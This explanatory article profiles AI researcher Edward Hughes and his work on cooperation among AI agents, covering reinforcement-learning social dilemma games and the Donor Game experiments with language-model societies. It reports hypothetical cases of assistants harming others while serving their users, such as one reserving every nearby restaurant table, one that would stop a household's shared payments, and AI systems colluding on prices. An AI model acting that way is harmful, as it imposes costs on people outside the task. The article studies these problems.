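# Edward Hughes on cooperation among AI agents as a safety problem

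## What does Edward Hughes say about cooperation among AI agents?

Edward Hughes is an AI researcher who studies how AI systems behave when many of them interact with each other and with people. Developers mostly train and test their systems one at a time, but Hughes thinks systems that each behave well alone may still do harm once thousands of them interact. He wants researchers to study the norms that form among them.

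Hughes came to the subject from theoretical physics. He earned his doctorate at Queen Mary University of London on applications of string theory to particle scattering, according to his Foresight Institute biography page, *Ed Hughes*. By January 2025 he had spent almost eight years at the AI lab DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. He worked there on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and later co-led a team building an "AI Scientist". He advises the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare, and the London School of Economics (LSE) lists an appointment for him until February 2027. He is now chief scientist of Inherent, a London lab he founded with three others. It launched publicly in May 2026 with $50m of seed funding, according to Tech.eu's *London-based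 AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise*.

Hughes did most of his research on cooperation with co-authors, and a joint paper is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks. The best source for his own opinions is a long interview from January 2025, *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Nathan Labenz hosted, and the other guest was Aron Vallinder, an independent researcher whom Hughes had mentored.

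### Some terms, and a jar of coffee money

Suppose five people share a house and keep a jar of money for milk and coffee. Each of them would save a little by not paying in, and could still drink the coffee. But if all five reason this way, nobody has any coffee. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Paying in is cooperating, holding back is defecting, and a housemate who drinks the coffee without paying is a free-rider. Many houses avoid the problem with a social norm, a shared rule of behaviour that members follow and enforce on one another, such as "whoever finishes the milk buys the next one". Housemates enforce this norm mostly by complaining when someone breaks it.

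When housemates move out and new ones move in, the newcomers learn the rule from those who stayed and perhaps adjust it. The versions that prevent conflict tend to last. This is cultural evolution on a very small scale. In the interview, Vallinder defined the term as change over time in whatever people pass on socially, from language to cooking techniques. It requires that these traits vary, that people inherit them from others, and that some spread more than others. Unlike genes, the traits can come from teachers and friends as well as parents, and people often alter them on purpose.

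Suppose one housemate has an LLM agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) set up to act towards a goal on someone's behalf. The housemate connects it to a bank account and asks it to cut household spending. Stopping the payments into the jar would satisfy that request.

### What tests of single systems miss

Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution that the AI community can get surprisingly "solipsistic". He did not blame anyone for this, since an individual is the easiest unit to study. The researcher sets a goal, checks whether the system reached it, and keeps training if it did not. But he argued that humans owe their success to living in societies. Unlike ants, which cooperate but cannot work out new ways of doing so, people rearrange how they work together as circumstances change. Language models now have some of that flexibility, and Hughes expects them to become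 part of society.

The argument so far gives a reason to look at groups of agents, but it does not show that anything is wrong with current training. A model that learned from human writing might pick up cooperative habits without anyone aiming for them, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Hughes also argued that when a hundred agents each pursue a goal that some user has set, they can produce what economists call "externalities", costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. His precedent was social media. Showing people more of what they like looked good for the user and the company, and he said the polarising effects were very hard to foresee because they arose only when platforms did it to everyone. Hughes spoke of the polarisation as settled, but social scientists still argue about how much of it the platforms caused. He also wondered, without predicting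 it, whether some changes might be hard to reverse. A material that changes phase when heated to 70 degrees may have to cool to 50 before it changes back, and a society might likewise have to retreat well past the point at which it changed.

Hughes also concluded that evaluations have a "blind spot" for whether cooperation builds up over time, at least in the very narrow setting he tested. He and Vallinder had run an experiment in which societies of one company's model learned to cooperate far better than societies of another's. Hughes had half expected the models to behave alike, since their developers all chase high scores on the same leaderboards and mathematics benchmarks.

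Hughes was criticizing capability benchmarks. His criticism also applies to safety tests, because a test with one model and one user cannot reveal an effect that appears only with a hundred agents, but he did not make that argument explicitly in the interview.

### The restaurant example

His favourite example is a dinner reservation. A user tells an assistant to book a 7pm table at a restaurant the user will like. To be safe, the assistant reserves a table at every restaurant within three blocks, asks the user to pick one, and cancels the rest.

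To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose twenty nearby restaurants have ten free tables each, and a hundred people want to eat at seven. If each person books one table, they fill half of the two hundred and everybody eats. If only one person has the greedy assistant, it ties up twenty tables for a while, and the other ninety-nine people still find room. But if all hundred have one, the first ten assistants take every table. The other ninety users see no vacancies, even though 190 tables will come free as soon as the first ten users choose where to eat.

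At that point, Hughes observed, having the assistant that books first matters even more. A user whose assistant books only one table is likely to get none, so, as with the coffee jar, each user has a reason to act selfishly, here by wanting a faster assistant that books more tables. The ten early users still get tables, but before anyone knows whose assistant will be early, a diner's chance of getting one at the first attempt has dropped from certainty to one in ten.

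A tester who examined any one of these assistants would see it do exactly what its user asked. Until now the problem has stayed small because of the effort it would take people. Hughes said that a human personal assistant in an office would not sit and click through twenty bookings, and that it would be pretty unethical to do so. Labenz said more generally that some parts of society may be stable only because getting round the rules is tedious for people, and that it is much less tedious for software. This is all a thought experiment, and Hughes did not cite a case of it happening.

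The example came up when Labenz asked whether better prompts could make any model cooperate. Hughes said some general-purpose instruction might exist, but he doubted it. Telling every agent to be cooperative doesn't specify what cooperation means in a particular situation. Drivers should stop at red lights, but a driver with nobody in front should creep a few centimetres over the line if that prevents an accident behind. An agent told only to "do what the user wants" would need to work out the social situation for itself.

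### Whose norms, and from when?

The same thought underlies his criticism of how people talk about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Hughes described a narrow view in which researchers will find out what humans want and need and then align AI with that. He associated this view with the popular media, praised many of the people who work on alignment, and thought the field was already broadening.

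His first objection was that norms differ from place to place. He credited the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield with the remark that, a few extreme cases aside, almost anything taboo in one society is acceptable in another. His second was that norms change, and that those around AI change within a year. A model fitted to one picture of what people want will reflect the time when it was trained. Hughes said psychologists long made a similar mistake by recording norms, mostly in Western countries, and neglecting how they come about. He would rather have systems that can cope with changing norms and take part in changing them.

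To illustrate where norms come from, Hughes cited the Nobel prize-winning economist Elinor Ostrom's study of Törbel, a village high in the Swiss Alps. The villagers graze cattle on common land. A 1517 regulation forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed over the winter, and a local official can fine those who do. As Hughes told it, Ostrom found that small groups can organise themselves very effectively without a distant authority to keep them in line. He warned that, as an AI person, he might be telling the story badly.

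The Törbel case supports Hughes's view that an agent has to learn local rules. The winter-feed rule works because it fits that pasture and those farmers, and it is hard to imagine anyone deriving it from a general list of human values. The case is weaker evidence for his view of what AI agents will do if left alone, since the villagers had centuries to get the rule right and could count each other's cows. Hughes also only touched on the problem that a system that adapts to the norms around it can adapt to bad ones. His answer was to keep listening to whether people think society is getting better, which helps only if they notice a problem in time.

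### Science, open-endedness and Inherent

Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "extremely excited about the future". His optimism draws on the same theory, since he regards science as the main driver of cultural evolution over the past 400 years. AI has already helped science through tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks agents could speed up work on cancer and climate change if they cooperated in very large numbers, forming and testing hypotheses together with humans, though he added that this carries risks. Vallinder pointed out that cooperation is not always welcome, as when AI systems collude on prices.

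The idea of AI that makes discoveries had been the subject of a position paper the year before. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that an AI able to outdo every human at a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable. Their definition depends on an observer, who watches a system turn out a series of artifacts (designs, say, or strategies for a game) and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t of them, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if for every t and every later T there is some T′, later still, with

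E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stopped learning at t would always have something harder to predict ahead. The system is learnable if for every T, and any t and t′ with t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that seeing more of the series always helps. A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon knows all there is to know about static. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails on learnability, because the old channels are no guide to the next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, passes within its one game: during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who study its play get better against it.

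The paper's safety discussion contains an early version of what Hughes said in the interview. Hughes and colleagues write that AI affects communities, markets and states as well as individuals, and that researchers should consider in advance how new artifacts might harm or benefit the "cooperative infrastructure of society". They mention feedback loops like those that cause flash crashes in financial markets. They also warn that a system of humans and AIs may go wrong as a whole even if each part is safe. In their example, two systems that are open-ended separately stop being open-ended when they interact, which would halt progress and leave people unable to respond to new problems.

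The paper has eight authors and reports no experiments to support these warnings. Hughes was joint first author, which is good evidence that he accepted them, but not that he wrote those paragraphs. The warnings also reveal a tension in the programme, because the authors want systems designed to become less predictable, and no test before release can cover behaviour that nobody could have predicted. They accept this and ask for monitoring and quick responses as problems arise.

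Hughes returned to self-improving AI in a talk at the RAAIS conference in 2025. According to an investor's summary in Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he compared such systems with children, whom people are not afraid to raise because education, institutions and norms surround them. By this reasoning, AI embedded in human culture could be safer than AI isolated in a lab. The comparison is loose, since children grow up slowly and cannot copy themselves.

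Hughes now pursues the scientific half of these ideas at Inherent. One of his co-founders, Tantum Collins, had worked with him on cooperative AI at DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI*. The lab's agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model that replicates published research and delegates the programming to a much larger model, GPT-5.5. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), with Hughes as joint last author, gave Faraday papers with one results figure blacked out and an hour to redo the experiment. Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 working alone on 60% of tasks from fields it had not trained on.

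Falck and colleagues count this as a weaker model successfully overseeing a stronger one. In one run, the larger model began to build a neural network by hand when it should have trained it, and Faraday stopped it. This kind of cooperation is useful, but it consists of one model directing the other as a tool. The two models work on the same task and have no competing users, so the problem with the restaurant tables cannot arise between them.

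When Faraday came out in August 2026, the remarks i-SCOOP relayed from Hughes were about scientific taste and how the lab had built the agent. No statement from him since mid-2025 on norms or cooperation among many AI agents has turned up. Most of the recent coverage is about Inherent, so he may well have discussed the subject elsewhere.

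## How did his experiments with reinforcement learning agents lead to this view?

Hughes first studied cooperation among agents far simpler than today's. For *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), he, Leibo and ten other colleagues put reinforcement learning agents into two small video games, five at a time, and let each one learn from its own score. The dilemmas were "intertemporal" because defecting brought an immediate reward and the harm came later. The groups did badly at both games. As a remedy, the researchers borrowed inequity aversion from behavioural economics, giving the agents a dislike of earning less or more than others.

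The team wanted to learn which individual traits lead human groups to cooperate. They also wanted to build agents with those traits, so that the agents might handle complicated group tasks as people do, but neither aim concerned safety.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid. An agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares and earns 1 point for each apple it collects. It can also fine another agent by hitting it with a beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fired and 50 from the target.

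In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a separate river. The more waste there is, the more slowly the apples grow, and once it covers 40% of the river, they stop growing altogether. Every game starts in that state, so nobody eats until somebody cleans the river. An agent at the river cannot pick apples, while those in the field can eat everything its work produces. The problem is the same as with the coffee jar, except that the agents contribute time instead of money.

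Harvest requires only restraint, like the common pasture at Törbel. Apples grow back by themselves, but only near other apples. An empty spot with at least three apples within two steps has a 5% chance of regrowing one at each time step, so the wait averages 20 steps. With two apples nearby the average wait is 50 steps, and with one it is 200. With none, nothing ever grows there again. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains one point and may ruin the patch for everyone for the rest of the 1,000-step game.

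The team confirmed that both games were social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect and comparing the average scores. In a social dilemma, an agent scores higher on average when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it alone cooperates. Defectors must also outscore cooperators when few agents cooperate, when many do, or in both cases.

The ordinary agents used A3C, a common learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than the agent predicted. They have trouble here because an agent that cleans the river or spares an apple gives up reward itself, while all five share the benefit. The benefit also comes late. Picking an apple earns a point immediately, but the bare patch may not reduce the agent's reward until hundreds of steps later, and trial and error is poor at connecting the two.

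One could instead reward every agent with the group's total score. Hughes and colleagues rejected this partly because they wanted to explain how cooperation arises among individuals with separate interests, and a shared score removes that separation. They also had practical objections. Each agent would get credit for what others did, making it harder to learn which of its own actions helped, especially in larger groups. In real settings, privacy might also prevent anyone from seeing the group's total.

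### Envy and guilt as numbers

The remedy came from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If agent i earns r_i in a group of N, its utility is

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over all the other agents j. The weight α sets how much it costs an agent to be behind the others, and β how much it costs to be ahead. The paper's nicknames for the two terms are envy and guilt, though they are only numbers that the algorithm subtracts from the score.

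The team got its strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one agent has 2 apples and the other four have 10 each, the average gap is 8, so envy subtracts 5 × 8 = 40 and the agent's utility is 2 − 40 = −38. If one agent has 10 apples and the other four have 2 each, guilt subtracts 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which leaves 9.6.

Envy leads to punishment because an agent can raise its utility by making a richer agent poorer. If the agent with 2 points spends one of them to fine a richer agent 50, its utility rises from −38 to about −33.

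Guilt looks too weak to matter. In a single round, an agent that is already ahead gains 1 from another apple and loses only 0.05. But the games last for many steps, and the team had to adapt the formula for that. Agents rarely eat at the same instant, so a comparison of scores at each step would find inequality everywhere, even between two agents taking turns at the same tree. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades with time:

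e_i(t) = γλ × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t).

Here γ is the discount the algorithm applies to later rewards, and λ is a setting the researchers choose. At each step the agent receives its actual reward, minus envy and guilt worked out from the running totals:

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0).

An apple now goes on producing guilt long after the agent has eaten it. If γλ were 0.975, an invented value, the apple would raise the agent's running total by 1 at first and by 0.975 a step later, and these amounts would sum to about 40 before the effect faded. If the agent stays ahead of the other four throughout, and we ignore discounting, an apple worth 1 point produces about 40 × 0.05 = 2 points of guilt. The agent can reduce that guilt by eating less or by helping the others to eat more.

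### What the agents learned

In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples than ordinary agents did. Cleaning is the quickest way to relieve guilt in this game because it grows apples for everyone else. Envy did not help, because a fine may drive a free-rider out of the field but doesn't make cleaning the river more rewarding.

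In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Envy brought a much larger one, even when only one agent had it. The envious agent fined those that over-picked, so the apples lasted. But each fine destroyed 51 points between the two agents involved, and the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines. Hughes and colleagues note that people in laboratory games also waste resources on punishment.

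The team also delayed the envy and guilt signals, and the benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation that the signals help by penalising harmful behaviour when it happens, so the agent does not have to trace a much later loss back to its cause.

Guilt makes cooperation the better choice only when enough agents already cooperate. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d > c, and that x of the N agents cooperate. A defector then earns (d − c)x/N more than the group average. If guilt has total weight w, defecting is worth d − w(d − c)x/N, which is less than c only when x > N/w. With a weight of 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. Cleanup has early cooperators because agents must learn to clean before anyone can score, while agents in Harvest start by learning to pick.

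Hughes and colleagues also compared their agents with people using the Dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%. In a version with apples and buttons, ordinary agents gave nothing, while agents with guilt sometimes gave away their own apples. Envy had protected the orchard in Harvest, but here it led agents to press a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, although they gained none themselves.

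### How far the 2018 result goes

The ordinary agents are a small, clear example of what Hughes later warned about. Each used an algorithm that works well for an agent on its own, but five of them together left everyone worse off. The remedy depended on the researchers, who wrote the preferences into the agents and tried a range of weights to find the best ones, so the result does not show where such preferences would come from.

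The method also required every agent to see every other agent's running total of rewards at every step. This requirement fits awkwardly with the team's decision not to reward agents for the group's total, which they had justified partly on privacy grounds. A restaurant-booking assistant, for example, has no way of knowing how well other people's evenings are going. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so the method worked only when nearly all the agents were guilty. Hughes and his co-authors acknowledged this weakness and expected that larger problems would need a mixture of methods.

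### A research field beside safety

Two years later, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a whole field of research. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, was the lead author, and the other seven worked at DeepMind. They complained that machine learning had paid too much attention to contests such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By their rough count, 10–15% of the references to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

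The agenda names four capabilities that agents need in order to cooperate, and illustrates them with simple games:

- **Understanding** means predicting what others will do, and knowing what they want. A researcher who would happily work on either of two problems, as long as a colleague joins in, may pick the wrong one if she does not know which the colleague prefers.
- **Communication** helps when knowing the payoffs is not enough. Two hunters get 1 each if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets −1.2, and hunting hares gives 0. If one of them says "stag" and the other believes it, both can safely go.
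- **Commitment** is for cases where talk is cheap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 1 each for cooperating and 0 each for defecting, but a lone defector gets 1.5 and the victim −0.5. If one player can bind herself to cooperate only if the other does, the other has to choose between 1 and 0, and cooperates.
- **Institutions** are the rules around a game, from courts to informal norms. They can make players meet again, keep track of reputations or punish defectors.

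Dafoe and colleagues treated norms, which are central to Hughes's later argument, as one kind of institution. They wanted AI systems that could recognise and follow norms, and asked how mixed groups of people and machines would create and enforce them. They thought the work was urgent because cooperation depends on habits and standards that become established early, so careless deployment of AI could lock society into bad ones. They also warned that cooperative skills could be used for collusion and coercion.

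The paper recommended adding cooperation as a research aim alongside safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness, rather than treating it as part of safety. It distinguished alignment, a "vertical" problem between a person and the machine that is supposed to serve that person, from cooperation, a "horizontal" problem between several parties whose wishes all count. The restaurant assistants' problem is purely horizontal.

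In practice, research on cooperation is harder to separate from research on alignment. The agenda takes agents' basic preferences as given and leaves changing them to alignment researchers, but the 2018 experiment had produced cooperation by changing those preferences. By 2025, Hughes was talking about norms as a matter for a broader kind of alignment.

### Reputation, and a test against people

The 2018 agents were supposed to help explain human cooperation, but the team had not watched people play Cleanup. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) studied 120 people and 120 artificial agents playing it in groups of five. In some rounds the players could tell one another apart and see who had been cleaning, while in others everyone else looked the same.

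The new agents' reward formula had the same form as the old one, but it compared how much each agent had cleaned instead of how much it had eaten. An agent lost between 2.4 and 3 for each unit it cleaned below the group average, but only 0.16 to 0.2 for each unit above it. Such an agent mainly avoids looking lazier than the rest, and to a small degree avoids being taken advantage of.

Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when others could identify them. The agents' result is not very surprising, because the researchers had given them a concern for reputation and then scrambled the information it relied on. How the groups organised the work was a better test of the model. Both people and agents took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories, and the groups that took turns more consistently earned more.

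The comparison also counted against the earlier model. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, reanalysed the same kind of experiment and pointed out that the guilt in the 2018 model depends on how rewards are spread, not on who receives them. Anonymity should therefore not affect it, yet anonymity made a large difference to people. The researchers do not claim that reputation is the only possible explanation. They also gave their agents an advantage by telling them from the start that contributing meant cleaning, whereas real groups have to work out the norm for themselves.

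### Learning from others

Hughes next worked on how agents could pick up behaviour from those around them. In *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, an online seminar held in April, Hughes (2022) credited cultural evolution with the steady growth of human understanding, communication, commitments and institutions, the four capabilities of the 2020 agenda. He called it an "important, tractable and under-explored path" towards AI that is safe, generally capable and cooperative. Hughes does not explain in the short abstract why this path would be safer than others, but he himself presents safety and cooperation there as parts of one goal.

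A DeepMind team that included Hughes had posted its first results the month before, in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The final version was published as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The agents moved through a simulated three-dimensional landscape and earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which they weren't told. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. For part of the time, the agent could follow an expert that knew the order.

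The researchers wanted to tell real learning from tagging along. They let E be the expert's score and measured the agent's score with the expert present throughout (A_full), present for the first half only (A_half), and absent (A_solo):

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows the expert perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves scores 0.75, because it gets full marks on the first half of the formula and half marks on the second. An agent that also remembers the route scores close to 1. During training, the agents first learned to follow and then to remember. In a simple version of the task, they then found the order by themselves and eventually did better than the expert. In 1,000 trials with two equally good routes, the trained agent always used the one it had seen.

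When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it just as readily and kept repeating it after the expert had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues described this as a safety problem and attributed it to training with experts that were nearly always right. They suggested exposing agents to a mixture of good and bad experts, so that the agents learn which ones to copy. This illustrates, in a very simple setting, the difficulty with Hughes's hope for systems that adapt to the norms around them. One member of the research team provided all the human demonstrations.

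### From building agents to testing products

In all these experiments, the researchers built the agents and could choose their goals and whom they learned from. Hughes and Vallinder did not have this control when they had large language models play a game of giving and receiving, because the models were already commercial products. They could only put the models together and see what happened. Hughes's question changed from what makes an agent cooperate to whether the agents people are about to use will cooperate, which is much closer to a safety test.

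Language also made it easier to include people in the experiments. Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution that human players in the grid worlds had needed to be good with a game controller, and that his team had to make sure people and agents could see the same things. With language models everything is text, so a person can join by typing. He thought experiments with people were the way to find out whether anything learned from artificial societies applies to the real one. He wanted to know whether people would behave differently after joining a society of cooperative or selfish models. He also hoped to see language models play public goods games, a family that includes Cleanup.

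## Do societies of language model agents learn to cooperate?

In late 2024, societies of agents built from one of three commercial models learned to cooperate, though not in every run. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) built small societies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. The agents played a game in which generosity makes everyone richer, but each gift leaves the giver poorer. Over ten generations, Claude's societies became much more generous in three of five runs, GPT-4o's became slightly less generous, and the generosity of Gemini's rose and fell. Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution that Vallinder did most of the hands-on work. All three models are long out of date, so the results don't show how their successors behave.

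### The Donor Game

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each start with 10 units of an unnamed resource. In every round they pair up, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor decides how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The roles swap in the next round. After 12 rounds the richer half of the agents survive.

Suppose every donor gives away everything. In round 1 each donor hands over 10, so the recipient ends up with 10 + 20 = 30 and the donor with nothing. In round 2 the agent with 30 gives it all to an agent with nothing, who then holds 60. This amount doubles every round, reaching 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 after round 12. Half the agents then hold that much and the other half hold nothing, so the average is 30,720, the highest possible. If nobody gives anything, the average stays at 10.

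Between those extremes the average climbs very steeply. If every donor gives the same share of its resources in every round, simple arithmetic produces these results:

| Share given each round | Average after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

A society that gives 80% ends up almost 14 times as rich as one that gives 50%, so large differences in scores can come from much smaller differences in generosity.

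Only the richer half of the agents survive, so giving lowers an agent's chance of survival unless it affects how others behave later. A donor that gives 10 units loses 30 relative to the recipient. Agents that receive in the last round have an unfair advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, and every agent receives last in one of the games.

Before the game, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy. When it is an agent's turn to give, it sees that strategy, how much it and the recipient hold, and a short history. The history covers what share the recipient gave away in the previous round and to whom, what share that second agent had given the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back. Between generations, six newcomers replace the six poorest agents. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into their own strategies. Vallinder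 and Hughes compare this to users switching to a new agent when they see theirs doing worse than other people's.

The experiment studied indirect reciprocity, which means helping someone to earn a good reputation that brings help from others later. Vallinder and Hughes therefore wanted to rule out pairs of agents returning each other's help, and they write that no agent faced the same partner twice. That cannot be literally true if everyone plays 12 rounds, because each agent has only 11 others to meet and, since roles alternate, can be paired with only six of them. Perhaps they meant that no agent gave to the same recipient twice. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the instructions for each decision did not include the donor's own past dealings.

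They also hid the number of rounds. A selfish agent that knew which round was the last would give nothing in it. The others would expect this and give nothing in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that self-interested players should never give in a game of finite length. Their proof assumes that the players know the length, so it does not quite fit agents that don't. Their stronger objection is that every donor received an accurate record of other agents' behaviour from a central source, which agents acting for separate users would often lack.

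### Why it matters whom someone refused

The history goes back further than the recipient's own last gift because simple reputations have a known weakness. Suppose the giver loses 1 with each gift and the recipient gains 2. Ana gives only to people who gave last time, Ben gives to everyone, and Cleo gives to nobody.

In a village full of Anas, everyone always gives. A Ben who moves in behaves like his neighbours and does equally well, so Bens can become common by chance. When Cleo arrives, Ben loses 1 by giving to her, but the next Ana he meets gives him 2, so he comes out 1 ahead. Ana loses nothing by turning Cleo away, but the next Ana she meets sees only that she gave nothing last time and refuses her, so she ends up with 0. Cleo gets 2 from Ben and gives nothing back. The Anas do worst of all, and once they have died out, nothing stops the Cleos from living off the Bens.

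Theorists call people like Ben second-order free-riders (Okada, 2020, *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*). They cooperate but leave it to others to refuse defectors.

The next donor can fix this by looking one step further back. If she can see that Cleo had been refusing everyone, she can treat Ana's refusal as justified punishment, which leaves Ana's good reputation intact. Ana then receives her 2 and does better than Ben. All eight of the simple norms that theorists have found to keep cooperation stable, known as the "leading eight", allow justified punishment. In the interview, Hughes called it policing. He and Vallinder also described a stricter version that counts Ben's gift to Cleo against him, which Hughes likened to catching someone who funds a criminal cabal.

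Justified punishment works only if people agree about who deserves it. As Okada points out, an onlooker who thinks well of Cleo will take Ana's refusal for meanness. The Donor Game avoids most of this problem because its histories are always accurate. Vallinder and Hughes designed them to contain just enough information for a norm of justified punishment to emerge.

### Fifteen runs

Each model had five runs. In the interview, Labenz put the final averages at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 for Claude and a couple of hundred for Gemini, with almost no growth for GPT-4o. If everyone gave at a steady rate, Claude's scores would correspond to donation rates of about three-quarters to four-fifths. A run cost 9 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with $6.90 for GPT-4o and $10.21 for Claude, so Gemini's results are weak evidence of what Google's best model of the time would have done.

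Individual societies varied a good deal around these averages. Several Gemini societies became richer for a few generations and then crashed. Two of Claude's five never became much richer, so it is odd that Vallinder and Hughes write in their discussion that Claude "reliably" produces cooperative communities.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs some generosity at the start to avoid ending in mutual defection. In the two Claude runs that failed, donations in the first generation averaged 44% and 47%. In the three that succeeded, they averaged 50%, 53% and 54%. The idea is plausible, because the Claude strategies in the paper mostly base each gift on what others gave recently, so a low start would reduce giving in later rounds. But the evidence is weak. If starting generosity made no difference, the two failures would still have the two lowest starts one time in ten. The supplement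 plots ten more Claude runs with the same settings, which could have been used to test the idea, but the paper reports neither their first-generation donations nor how many of them succeeded.

A threshold could not explain the gap between models either. In the best runs, Claude's first generation was not much more generous than Gemini's.

Changing the size of the reward made little difference. When recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the gift instead of twice, Claude's societies still improved, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's declined.

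In another variant, donors could also spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Such costly punishment often helps groups of people cooperate in laboratory experiments. Gemini's agents used it in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer, much as the envious agents in Harvest had wasted apples on fines. GPT-4o's agents used it in 1.65% of encounters, with little effect.

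Claude's agents punished others in only 0.06% of encounters, yet their average score went up. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to cooperate better. But that rate amounts to only about four punishments in the 7,200 encounters across five runs, which can hardly have changed much by themselves. The threat of punishment may have raised the score, since the instructions warned every agent that others might punish it. The increase may also be due to chance, because Claude's runs varied a lot even without punishment.

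### Selection, or a habit of rounding up?

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for Claude's improvement. Its agents may start out more generous. They may be better at withholding gifts from free-riders, so that generous agents survive more often. Or the newcomers may tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they have just read, regardless of which agents survived.

The best run of each model offers some support for the second explanation. The average share given rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Selection increasingly favoured generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. Still, Vallinder and Hughes call the effect "quite weak".

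The third explanation would undermine the experiment's main idea. If Claude usually raises the numbers slightly when asked to improve on a strategy, and GPT-4o usually lowers them, societies would drift in those directions even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. They did not put newcomers into a fixed population and compare what they write, which would settle the question. Vallinder and Hughes (2025) mention only the first two explanations in their conference summary, also titled *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*.

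For this reason, a later experiment on selection among trading agents, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), included a neutral condition without selection. The Donor Game needs the same control. We can safely say that Claude's societies became more cooperative, but until someone runs that control, it is a guess that cooperation evolved because it was rewarded.

### Did the agents form a norm?

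One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40% at first and then the average of the three donations in the history, within limits. A randomly chosen Claude agent from the tenth generation had a far more elaborate strategy. It opened with 62%, then gave a weighted average of the three donations plus 19 percentage points. The weights were 76% on the recipient's own donation, 19% on the donation by the agent the recipient had given to, and 5% on the oldest. It applied a harsher rule to recipients that had given less than 24%. The strategy also included small random adjustments and a bonus for the last 14% of rounds, which could never apply because no agent knew when the game would end.

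GPT-4o's strategies went the other way. One from the first generation opened with 20%, and two from the tenth opened with 6%.

Vallinder and Hughes regard Claude's strategies as increasingly complex ways of punishing free-riders and rewarding cooperation, partly by using information about how the recipient's partner had behaved. The strategy punishes meanness only mildly, since even a recipient that gave nothing gets about a quarter of the donor's resources. It also makes no allowance for justified punishment, because an agent that gave nothing receives the same amount whether the partner it refused had been stingy or generous.

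For recipients that gave a little more, the rule is backwards, because it rewards holding back from a generous partner more than holding back from a mean one. If a recipient gave 30% and the oldest donation in the history was 50%, the strategy awards it about 46% when its partner had given 10%, and about 60% when its partner had given 80%. The strategy uses the partner's record to raise or lower the gift as a sign of how generous everyone is, but not to judge whether the recipient was right to hold back.

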